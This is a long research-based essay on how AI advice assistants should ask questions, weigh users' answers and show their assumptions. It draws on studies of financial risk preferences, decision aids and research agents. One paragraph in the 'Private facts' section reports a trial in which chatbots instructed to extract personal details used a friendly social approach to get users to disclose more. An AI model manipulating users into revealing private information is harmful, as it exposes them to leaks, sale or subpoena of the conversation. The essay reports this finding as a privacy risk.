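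Most savers can fairly easily say when they will need their money. It is harder for them to say how they would feel if a third of it vanished, because they have to imagine an experience they may never have had, so more of them will probably choose the middle option. But people asking for advice have more reason to make an effort than survey respondents do, because their answers affect the advice they get.

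Shoppers seem fairly patient with questions that help them find what they want. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), Zou, Kanoulas and Liu had participants look for a particular product by answering a system's questions about it. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. Some gave up because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant.

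Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product description, a high error rate for questions with a factual answer. In the savings example, a 15% error rate would cut the value of the timing question from 24 points to about 16.

In a later user study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou and colleagues varied the quality of the clarifying questions shown to people searching for information. Good questions improved both their results and their satisfaction, but poor and even middling ones left users worse off than if they had searched without any questions.

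Abandonment is the largest drawback of asking questions when it happens, because the user leaves without any advice. Suppose that savers who give up keep their money in a savings account, which is worth 66 points on average in the example. If one saver in ten leaves when the assistant asks about timing, the value of the question falls from 24 points to about 21, so it is still clearly worth asking. Now suppose the assistant asks ten questions before advising, only the one about timing matters, and each question loses a tenth of the remaining users. Then only 35% of users get the advice, and the interview is worth less than 6 points, before counting anyone's effort.

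### Private facts

Good advice often depends on facts that people would rather keep to themselves, such as debts, drinking, pregnancy or an unhappy marriage. When asked, the simulated patient admitted drinking hand sanitizer because the language model playing the role was following a case file, but a real patient might have denied it.

People's reluctance to answer is also a poor measure of the privacy they lose. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which had instructions to extract personal details. Those chatbots obtained significantly more information than the ordinary ones. The most effective ones used a social approach, which didn't make people feel much more at risk. A question that feels harmless can therefore still leave the user exposed if someone later leaks,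 sells or subpoenas the conversation.

Conditional answers let users apply advice without revealing personal information, an advantage that the calculations in earlier sections left out. For example, a user who reads "If you have credit card debt, pay that off first" can follow the advice without telling anyone about the debt. When the assistant needs to ask, it can ask only for what the decision requires. To compare paying off a loan with buying a stock fund, it may only need to know whether the loan's interest rate is above about 6%, not who the lender is or how the user came to owe the money.

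### Making questions easier to answer

Designers have several ways to reduce these costs, and the evidence for them is uneven.

An assistant that asks one question at a time can use each reply to choose the next question. Nori and colleagues compared this approach with batches of up to five questions or three tests, using 56 of their cases. Accuracy was 83.9% either way, but the average cost was $3,991 with single steps and $5,084 with batches. The patients were simulated, so the comparison doesn't measure how tedious users find extra turns. In a chat about savings, a single question seems better because the first reply may settle the matter. If the assistant is certain to need three short facts, asking for them together could save the user time.

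Tapping an answer option such as "within three years" takes less effort than writing a reply, and a list of options shows users what kind of answer would help. But the list can also influence their choice. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani et al., 2020) examines how users of a major search engine responded to clarifying questions with clickable answers. The position and presentation of the answers affected which ones people clicked, even though reading them all took little effort. A list should leave room for a free reply.

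A skip button can state the default it will apply, such as "Skip (I'll assume you have no card debt)". This design appears to be untested in chat advice, but survey research has studied a similar option. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues analyzed nine survey experiments in which some respondents could choose "no opinion". People were more likely to choose it if they had less education, and when the question came later in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less reliable, which suggests that many who chose it could have given a meaningful answer. Tired users and those with less schooling might therefore be the most likely to use an easy skip button, and the default will fit some of them badly, though stating it at least lets them see what they are accepting.

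Explaining why an assistant wants personal information may not make users more willing to share it. In *Making Decisions about Privacy*, Knijnenburg and Kobsa (2013) tested such explanations with 493 people, using a mock-up of an app that recommended other apps. Participants who saw a message justifying each request considered the messages valuable, but they disclosed no more than the others, and their trust and satisfaction were lower. A justification may remind people that there is something to worry about. Participants also disclosed more of whatever the app asked for first, so an assistant should probably begin with the question that matters most. Users will then also reach that question before they tire of answering.

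The result may not carry over fully to advice, because an assistant's reason for asking can be useful to the user in itself, while an app's justification for collecting data rarely is. A user who reads "I'm asking about debts because paying off a card usually beats investing" has learned something even if they leave without answering.

An assistant can give a provisional answer before asking a question. Users then have an answer even if they abandon the conversation, and they can see what the question is for. Users liked Google's health assistant, which worked this way, but the study compared the whole design with an ordinary chatbot, so it is unclear how much the provisional answers contributed. The risk is that someone acts on the provisional answer and ignores the question. A saver who buys a stock fund right away can usually sell it again. For a sudden, severe headache, the provisional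 answer should be cautious and tell the user to get emergency help now and answer questions on the way.

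## How far a user's answers can be trusted

When shoppers answered a system's questions about a product, researchers could count the mistakes by checking the answers against the product description. An assistant that asks about a user's risk tolerance has no such description to check against, and the answer may differ from what the user really wants. People misread questions and answer differently on different days. Sometimes they have no settled preference until someone asks, and the form of the question helps shape it.

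### Preferences that form when someone asks

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- **Risky bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Both bets pay just under $4 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

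Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one in 43% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless mistakes could explain this, assuming that students had one true ranking of the bets and made random errors in both choosing and pricing, but no error rates fitted the figures. They concluded that people use a different method for each task. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance of losing. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more.

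The pattern survived real payoffs and careful instructions. In a smaller experiment, 11 of 14 students reversed at least once, and the experimenters tried to talk them out of it. Six gave in easily, three changed their answers only after seeing how someone could exploit them to take their points repeatedly, and two refused to change. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had picked the safe bet all three times but had also asked more for the risky bet each time. Repeating either question would not have revealed the problem, because he answered each one consistently.

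Preferences about waiting for money can reverse too, as Slovic reported in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When they put a cash value on each, 75% valued the later payment more. An assistant trying to find out how patient a saver is could get opposite answers from two reasonable questions.

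Economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person asking a chatbot about savings gets none of these. Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences on the spot when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as one about a job, a home or surgery.

### The same question on another day

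*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people change their answer to a single question. It uses the Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked the same US households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers ranging from none to substantial. In 3,712 households, the same person answered both times. Of these people, 41% gave a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels.

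The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47. If nobody's attitude changed, it measures *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than noise. Some attitudes probably did change, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the interviews. The average answer barely changed, but real changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

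In a second dataset, collected outside the crisis, 171 people in Basel and Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and did so again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by at least two points.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025) covers 358 measures of risk preference. It puts the average reliability of questions about people's willingness to take risks at 0.61, compared with only 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between gambles in a laboratory. An assistant therefore wouldn't get a steadier answer by replacing its question with a short gambling game. The two types of measure were also barely correlated with each other, at about 0.1 or less.

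### What a changed answer does to the advice

Bakshi and colleagues then measured how much these changes affect advice from AI models. They drew 800 households from the US survey and wrote a profile of each, with age, education, income, net worth, financial assets and one answer to the risk question. Seven models received each profile twice, with only the risk answer changed from the 2007 one to the 2009 one. Each time, they recommended a share of financial assets to hold in stocks. The table gives the average change in that share, in percentage points.

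| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, a 30-point change means moving about $11,000 into or out of stocks. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The ratings from Basel and Berlin also moved the advice by 11 to 18 points, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation.

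The swings are this large because models base the share in stocks mainly on stated risk tolerance, as Ross and Lo also found. Bakshi and colleagues gave the models 100 further profiles, each with every risk rating from 0 to 10. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 clients, whatever their age or wealth. At 10, the models recommended 48 to 72 percentage points more in stocks than at 0. Based on what real households own, the same clients would hold between 26% and 37% in stocks across the whole scale. But households are slow to adjust their investments, so their holdings are a weak guide to what they should own.

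Young clients get the least stable advice. The advice changed by an average of 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often (53% against 34%), and the models limited how much older clients could hold in stocks, whatever they said about risk. Poorer households also saw larger changes, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, income and education.

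A human adviser who relied on a single answer would give equally unstable advice. Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that the models do worse than people.

### How much an answer should count

Advice should respond to a changed answer to some extent, because the answer carries some information about the client. Classical test theory, the statistics of errors in tests and questionnaires, provides a way to calculate how much:

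best estimate = prediction from other facts + weight × (answer − prediction from other facts)

weight = (reliability − share predicted by other facts) ÷ (1 − share predicted by other facts)

To see where the weight comes from, set the total variation in people's answers to 1.

1. In the US survey, facts such as age and income predict 0.21 of the variation. The other 0.79 is what the answer adds.
2. Reliability is 0.47, so real differences in attitude make up 0.47 of the total.
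3. Facts can't predict random noise, so the 0.21 they predict must be part of the 0.47. That leaves 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of real variation that the facts miss.
4. Of the 0.79 that the answer adds, 0.26 is therefore real. The weight is 0.26 ÷ 0.79 = 0.33.

Suppose the four answers are numbered from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and a client's age and finances predict a 2. If the client answers 3, the best estimate of their attitude is 2.33, which gives the answer a weight of about a third. The better the other facts predict the client's attitude, the less weight a single answer should get. If they predict nothing, the answer's weight equals its reliability.

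This calculation requires three assumptions:

- The answer is a true attitude plus noise, and the noise doesn't depend on the attitude.
- The noise doesn't depend on the other facts either.
- The attitude stayed the same between the two interviews.

All three assumptions are doubtful. A client who truly wants no risk can't choose anything lower, so any error in their answer overstates the risk they want. Young people's answers may also contain more random error than old people's, in which case a single weight is too high for the young and too low for the old. If some attitudes really changed between 2007 and 2009, the true reliability is above 0.47 and the weight should be higher.

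Constructed preferences are a more basic problem, because there may be no true attitude to estimate. The student who priced the risky bet higher three times would look reliable in a retest. Reliability measures how consistently people answer the same question, so it can't show that a different question would have produced a different answer.

Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the models already discount answers by adding a line to the prompt saying that answers to the risk question are very reliable. Five of the seven models reacted to a changed answer about as strongly without that line as with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted 89% as strongly without the line, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%. An adviser applying the weight above would have reacted only 33% as strongly.

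By this standard, the models' advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. That comparison needs two further assumptions: that a model's recommended share in stocks rises in a straight line with the answer, and that the added line made it take the answer at full value. A model might have ignored the line and discounted the answer anyway, in which case the figures overstate the excess. They also depend on the reliability:

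| Reliability | Source of the figure | Weight | Models' change compared with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | US survey, two years apart | 0.33 | 2.4–3.3 times |
| 0.57 | Basel and Berlin, six months apart | 0.46 | 1.8–2.4 times |
| 0.68 | Average for stated risk measures in the Basel–Berlin study | 0.59 | 1.4–1.8 times |
| 0.80 | Higher than any known retest of a single question | 0.75 | 1.1–1.5 times |

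The weight is probably closer to a half than a third, given the crisis and the meta-analysis average of 0.61. The models still overreact at that weight, but by a factor of about two rather than three.

### Warning the model or asking more questions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that users' answers are noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This cut the average change in advice by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

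The warning also raised the average recommendation for clients who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22% in stocks, and lowered it by 6 to 8 points for clients with the two riskiest answers. The formula would move each client towards what their own facts predict, which hardly affects the average recommendation. The models instead moved everyone towards a generic middle allocation and gave more weight to age. A developer who wants to discount answers would do better to calculate the adjusted score in ordinary code and pass it to the model, as Bakshi and colleagues recommend.

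Giving the models each client's answers to three more questions, about how likely they were to make particular investments, was also disappointing. The advice became steadier, but differences between clients shrank by about as much, and the advice became more cautious for everyone. These questions were about specific products, so they weren't repeated measurements of the same attitude. Three equally good versions of the original question should in theory raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, which would raise the weight to about two-thirds. Nobody has tested this with the models, although the meta-analysis found that measures with several questions are considerably more reliable than those with one.

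### Asking about a changed answer

A warning affects every client, whether or not their answer is a mistake. A follow-up question can separate mistaken answers from correct ones. Bakshi and colleagues tested one on 200 of the households. They presented the 2007 answer as the client's previous answer, along with a new answer one level away. The adviser asked which statement described the client now, and whether any difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client replied that they had misunderstood and the old answer still held, while in another they confirmed the change.

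The table shows the average change in the percentage of money the model recommended putting in stocks, in percentage points. Ideally, the first column would be zero and the second would stay as high as when the model gave advice immediately.

| | Client made a mistake | Client really changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Model gets the noise warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Adviser asks the follow-up question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

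The warning cut both figures by about half, because the model could not tell the clients apart. The follow-up question almost eliminated the unwanted change and kept the response to the real one. This held for all seven models.

However, the clients' replies were scripted and as clear as possible. A client who had made a mistake said so and named the correct answer. The result therefore shows that models can use a clear explanation, but whether real users can give one remains untested. The question also offered "uncertainty" as a possible reason, but no scripted client chose it, and it may well be the most common reason in real life. A new user also has no earlier answer to compare with the current one, so the assistant would have to look for conflicts between the answer and the user's other facts.

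Some evidence comes from *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), which gave 596 students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same choice often appeared in two forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for the choices to differ. The student could then change one choice, both or neither.

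Among the 237 students who returned for a second session a few weeks later, conflicts of this kind fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. The researchers estimated that the variance of the noise in the students' choices fell by 70%. They found no sign that students became more or less willing to take risks overall, so the procedure seems to have reduced noise without biasing the choices.

The researchers also asked students about choices that were already consistent, to check whether the question itself hinted that they should change their answers. Students revised only 1.9% of those choices, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting ones, so they weren't simply changing whatever they were asked about. But they may still have guessed that consistency was the right answer. Each session also took about an hour, far longer than most people would spend answering a chatbot's questions.

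### Reminding people of what they said before

The wording of a follow-up question affects how accurately people answer it. In *Is that still the same?*, Jäckle and Eckman (2016) compared ways of asking about facts such as jobs and benefits after reminding people of their previous answer. In a German telephone survey, they checked the replies against official records. Every wording that included a reminder reduced reports of change, and "Is that still the case?" was the most accurate overall.

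Reminders can also preserve mistakes. Eggs and Jäckle, in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied a survey that had accidentally shown some people the wrong previous answer about whether they received a welfare benefit. According to Jäckle and Eckman, most of those people didn't correct it. Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues, in *Dependent interviewing*, warn that reminders can introduce systematic error even as they reduce random error. A wrong reminder about a preference is presumably even harder to notice, since people can't look up the truth.

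If an assistant's saved note wrongly describes a user as a long-term investor, the user may still quickly say yes when asked, "You're investing for the long term. Is that still the case?" The assistant could instead ask when the user needs the money, compare the reply with the note, and mention the note only if the two disagree. Some surveys already do this. Asking this way takes more effort from users whose situation hasn't changed, so it makes most sense for parameters that could reverse the advice.

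### Correcting an answer or overriding the person

Moving a client from 4% to 22% in stocks corrects a mistake if they ticked the wrong box, but overrides their wishes if they meant what they said. A single answer can't show which has happened. The formula is less crude than the warning, but it also can't distinguish a wealthy 30-year-old who truly wants no risk from one who misread the question. It minimizes the average error across many clients, so it does worst for people with firm but unusual preferences.

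An adviser often has good reasons to recommend less risk than a client asks for, and they don't require doubting the client's answer. If the client's risk capacity is low, the adviser can accept that the client is willing to take the risk and explain why they can't afford to. This argument doesn't justify recommending more risk than a client wants, because being able to afford a loss doesn't oblige anyone to risk one. If a young client's caution is likely to mean much less money in retirement, the assistant should explain that and leave the decision to the client.

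How far an assistant may discount an answer also depends on the kind of answer. Few people who rate themselves 7 out of 10 would object if the assistant treated them as a 6, since the number was a rough guess. A statement like "I don't want to lose any of this money" is closer to an instruction, as is a preference that the user has explained or repeated. Value judgements leave even less room for discounting. If a user wants to leave half their savings to charity, an assistant that adjusted that amount towards what similar people give would be replacing the user's values with other people's.

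Asking a follow-up question respects the user more than silently adjusting the answer, but it can still influence them. Slovic describes an argument about informed consent by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create those preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

An assistant can also influence users by choosing which answers to question. If it asks "Are you sure?" only when an answer seems too cautious, some users will change their minds, and its users as a whole will take more risk, even if the wording is neutral. It should be just as ready to question an answer that seems too bold.

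## Showing assumptions and testing how much they matter

When advice depends on a forecast, such as what stocks will return over the next ten years, the assistant can show the user the value it chose and explain what would change if that value were wrong. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing the assumptions behind a result to see how much the result changes. It helps the assistant decide which assumptions are worth showing.

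### A loan or an investment

Suppose a user has $10,000 and a loan that charges 6% interest, and asks whether to put the money towards the loan or invest it. The assistant assumes that an investment would return 7% a year for ten years. To keep the sums simple, it ignores tax and treats the interest saved as compounding, as if each dollar of saved interest went on to earn 6% as well. Then

lead from investing = $10,000 × [(1 + return)^years − 1.06^years]

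Investing produces about $19,700 and repaying the loan about $17,900, so investing leads by $1,763. A one-at-a-time sensitivity table changes a single parameter and leaves the others as they were:

| Parameter | Low value | Lead from investing | High value | Lead from investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 4% | −$3,106 | 9% | $5,765 |
| Horizon | 5 years | $643 | 20 years | $6,625 |
| Amount | $5,000 | $882 | $20,000 | $3,526 |

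Only the return changes which option is better. Its *break-even value*, where the best advice switches, is 6%, because the investment then earns the same rate as the loan charges. The horizon can't reverse the advice, since any return above 6% beats the loan over any number of years.

The assistant should therefore show the return and its break-even value, but it can leave out the horizon. It could say, "I'd expect about 7% a year from investing, which beats your loan. Below 6%, paying off the loan is better." If the user had asked how much they would gain, the assistant would have to show the horizon too.

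The $1,763 lead from investing is uncertain. If returns average 7% over the long run, vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 18%, and don't depend on the previous year's return, investing has only about a 57% chance of beating 6% over ten years. The chance is about 55% over five years and 60% over twenty, so the horizon makes little difference here either. Repaying the loan earns 6% for certain, and a cautious person could reasonably prefer that. The formula leaves out risk tolerance, which can reverse the advice, so the assistant should also mention that the 7% isn't guaranteed.

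### Ways to present the result

Stating an assumption alone, such as "I've assumed a 7% return", helps only users who know whether 7% is reasonable and how a different figure would change the advice. A conditional answer, such as "Invest if you expect more than 6%, otherwise repay the loan", shows how the advice depends on the return but leaves users to forecast it. An assistant can avoid both problems by giving its forecast and the break-even value together.

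An assistant can also give a break-even value instead of asking a question. If the user hadn't mentioned the loan's interest rate, the assistant could say that loans with rates above about 7% are worth paying off first, and the user could check their own rate. In the savings example, the break-even value was a one-in-three chance of needing the money soon, the point at which the advice switched.

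A tornado chart draws the sensitivity table as horizontal bars, one for each parameter, with the longest at the top so that the stack narrows like a tornado. In the loan example, the bar for the return is about $8,900 long, the one for the horizon $6,000 and the one for the amount $2,600. A parameter affects the decision only if its bar crosses zero, so the horizon doesn't affect it, even though its bar is about two-thirds as long as the return's.

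The length of each bar also depends on the range of values that the analyst tries. That range should cover the values that could realistically occur. Moving every parameter by the same percentage can produce too narrow a range. For example, moving the return by a tenth in each direction gives 6.3% and 7.7%, and investing leads at both, so the test would miss the reversal. With the figures above, about a third of ten-year periods would have average returns below 1% or above 13%, so even 4% to 9% is rather narrow.

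### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Changing one parameter at a time misses interactions, where the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another. A two-way table shows how the return and the horizon interact in the loan example:

| Return | Lead after 5 years | Lead after 10 years | Lead after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −$1,216 | −$3,106 | −$10,160 |
| 7% | $643 | $1,763 | $6,625 |
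| 9% | $2,004 | $5,765 | $23,973 |

A longer horizon strengthens the case for investing at 7% or 9% and weakens it at 4%. The earlier table couldn't show this because it included different horizons only at 7%.

Two changes can also reverse the advice together even if neither would alone. If the return is 6.4% instead of 7%, investing still leads by $687. If the return is 7% but the fund charges a yearly fee of half a percentage point, investing leads by $863. With both changes, the user earns about 5.9% a year, and investing leaves them $168 behind.

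The horizon matters if the user pays tax on the gain when they sell. With a 20% tax and a 7% return, investing trails by $171 after ten years but leads by $886 after twenty, because the gains have longer to compound before the tax is due. An assistant that dropped the horizon after the simple test should include it again for a user who will pay this tax.

A scenario changes several parameters together to describe one possible future. In a recession, for example, returns might be low, and the user might lose their job and have to sell after five years instead of ten. These misfortunes often come together, but a table that changes one parameter at a time never combines them. Scenarios are easy to picture, although people shown a set of three may pick the middle one without asking how likely it is.

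None of these methods can test a parameter that isn't in the calculation. The loan formula doesn't include early repayment penalties or an employer's matching pension contributions. It also doesn't account for the fact that money paid to a lender is no longer available for emergencies, such as a car repair. An assistant can run a thorough sensitivity analysis and still overlook the user's lack of emergency savings.

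### Calculators that users can adjust

An adjustable calculator lets users test the assumptions themselves. Since 2007, The New York Times has offered one that compares renting a home with buying. Inman's *New York Times raises the bar on rent vs buy calculators* (2014) reported that the newspaper updated it that year so that readers could make many more of the choices. My Money Blog's *Best Buy vs Rent Calculator Ever* lists inputs readers could change, including the home's price, how long they would own it, the mortgage terms, and the growth of home prices, rents and investments.

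Some of these inputs are facts and plans that readers know, but others are forecasts that few readers can make. Most readers will probably keep the calculator's default forecasts, so the quality of the answer depends heavily on those defaults.

NerdWallet's *Rent vs Buy Calculator* shows how to state a default well. It starts with a down payment of 9% of the purchase price and explains that this is the median for first-time buyers, citing the National Association of Realtors. A reader who assumed they needed 20% learns that first-time buyers typically put down less. The calculator also charts whether and when buying breaks even with renting.

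Readers can't adjust assumptions built into a calculator's design. UrbanTurf's *The New and Improved Rent v. Buy Calculator* criticized the Times calculator for applying one growth rate to the whole period, so a reader who entered 5% got 5% every year. Home prices can fall for several years and then recover, which matters a great deal to someone who has to sell in year three. The calculator also compares long-run costs and doesn't check what the reader can afford today. The Times states this limit next to the result, according to NGPF's *Is it Better to Rent or Buy* (2024), a lesson page for personal finance classes.

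A chat assistant can do the same job as a calculator. The user types "What if stocks only return 5%?" and the assistant recalculates the answer. But users will ask this only if they know the return is worth changing.

Most readers leave interactive features alone. Gregor Aisch, a graphics editor at the New York Times, found that about 15% of readers clicked a prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015. People later repeated this as proof that 85% of readers ignore interactive graphics, but Aisch's *In Defense of Interactive Graphics* argues that those readers had seen the graphics and just hadn't clicked. He advised keeping interactive features but never hiding crucial information behind them. In the loan example, this means putting the 6% break-even value in the first lines of the answer, not behind a slider.

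Interaction can also be counterproductive. Zikmund-Fisher, Dickson and Witteman (2011), in *Cool but Counterproductive*, asked more than 3,300 people to imagine choosing between two radiation treatments for thyroid cancer. Some saw finished charts of the side effects, while others saw the same numbers and had to fill in the charts by clicking or dragging.

| | Finished charts | Charts to fill in |
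|---|---|---|
| Gave up on the pages with the charts | 3% | 23% |
| Median time on those pages, if they continued | 52 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Chose the better treatment when it had clearly lower risks | 73.8% | 61.6% |

Even people who filled in every chart correctly chose the better treatment only 67.5% of the time. This result may not apply to calculators, because the people filling in charts were copying numbers already on the page, while changing an assumption in a calculator gives the user new information.

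Other evidence on interactive risk displays is mixed. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* describes a study in which people judged side effects more accurately after drawing a bar graph than after looking at one. In *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation*, people became less willing to attend risky events after learning about the risk on an interactive site, especially if they had underestimated it. Interaction seems more likely to help when it corrects a mistaken belief than when it adds work.

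### Evidence from decision aids

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how to present a decision to the person who has to make it. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, has pooled trials of these aids since 2003. Its latest review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 71 decisions in 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants.

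Compared with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing at all, the aids had these effects:

- Knowledge scores rose by about 12 points out of 100.
- People were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
- People were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.
- The share of people who left the decision to the clinician fell by 28%.
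- Regret about the decision didn't change.

Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as high, except on whether choices matched patients' values, where it is moderate. Consultations took about a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used the aid together, but were not longer when the patient used it beforehand.

These results support showing people what a decision depends on, but they don't isolate the effect of showing assumptions, because a decision aid combines information, risk figures and help with values. Experts also prepare each aid in advance for a single decision, while an assistant has to put together something similar in seconds for a question it may never have seen.

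In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) reviewed 43 randomized trials of methods that decision aids use to help people clarify their values. The methods ranged from listing pros and cons to adaptive conjoint analysis. Eleven of the trials measured how many people made choices that conflicted with their own stated values. Across those trials, the methods reduced that share by 4 percentage points, a modest gain for the extra work.

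The best results came from methods in which people state how much each feature matters to them and a calculation then shows how well each option fits. In trials that compared methods directly, people also preferred to see how the options matched their answers. For the loan, an assistant could ask how much the user values a guaranteed result and quick access to the money, then show how repaying and investing compare on each.

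Part of this advantage may be circular. Telling people which option fits their stated values will lead to more choices that fit those values, even if people stated them poorly. Witteman and colleagues raise this possibility. They also note that a fixed list of features may leave out something the user cares about, and that studies of imaginary decisions heavily influenced their main findings.

### Whether people correct what they see

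A stated assumption helps most if users replace it when it is wrong for them. Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2013), in *What Will My Account Really Be Worth?*, provide a test in an experiment with 16,881 employees of the University of Minnesota. Some employees received a brochure with a projection of how much extra contributions would add to their retirement savings. The researchers varied the assumptions at random:

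- an investment return of 3%, 5% or 7%
- retirement at 65 or 67
- example contributions of up to $250 or up to $500 per pay period

The brochures stated these assumptions, and an online tool let the same employees change the return and the retirement age. Even so, employees who were randomly shown the later retirement age or the larger example contributions raised their own contributions by more. That shouldn't have happened if people had replaced the random values with their own. The next section explains this effect.

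The assumed return had no detectable effect on saving, even though moving it from 3% to 7% roughly doubles the projected balance for someone thirty years from retirement. People may have ignored the figure, or some may have saved more and others less, because a higher return makes each dollar saved more rewarding but also reduces how much people need to save. Either way, people's silence about a displayed return doesn't show that they have checked it and agree with it.

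Employees who received the full projection, including retirement income, raised their yearly contributions by $85 more than those who received nothing. *Motivated Saving* (Smyrnis, Bateman and colleagues, 2021) reports that other field studies of projections have also found modest short-term increases, but no effects in the longer term.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface for an AI agent that looks things up on the web. The interface listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used both this interface and an ordinary record of the agent's steps to check the agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

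| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The rise in confidence is still a concern, because a list of sensible assumptions can reassure people about an answer that is wrong for another reason. One participant accepted a result because the planning steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

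Three of the twelve participants said they would have changed the listed assumptions if the task had been their own, but the interface gave them no way to do so. A participant in an earlier study by the same team suggested putting the most important assumptions first. Sensitivity analysis identifies which assumptions could reverse the advice, so those can go at the top and the rest can go further down or be left out.

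Designers can also require people to think about the assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) includes a quiz in which users pick out the assumptions behind each step of an AI's plan. A quiz could suit a costly project, but most people who ask about a loan would find it tiresome. A single direct question, such as "Does 7% seem reasonable to you?", takes less effort but is also easier to agree to without thinking.

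### When research agents state their assumptions

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents state their assumptions. They studied deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks and compared each unsuccessful first question with the final version. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information included the scope (such as the period or population the user cared about) in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

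The experiment then had four steps:

1. Wen and colleagues took complete questions from three benchmarks and had a language model remove the scope, the technical terms, the preferences or all three. Two of the researchers checked the results.
2. Three agents answered both the complete and the incomplete versions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models that their developers trained for research, while GPT-5.4 is a general model with search tools.
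3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer against what the complete question had asked for.
4. A further model sorted the responses to incomplete questions into three classes. In "ask", the agent requested clarification. In "assume", it recognized the gap, stated an assumption and continued. In "unaware", it answered as if nothing were missing. The sorting agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 192 responses.

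The table shows what happened when all three kinds of information were missing.

| Benchmark | Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | <1% | 13% | 87% | −63% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 18% | 8% | 74% | −65% |
| | Tongyi | 1% | 6% | 93% | −60% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1% | 13% | 86% | −36% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 13% | 14% | 73% | −26% |
| | Tongyi | <1% | 16% | 84% | −53% |
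| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1% | 51% | 48% | −44% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 13% | 33% | 55% | −45% |
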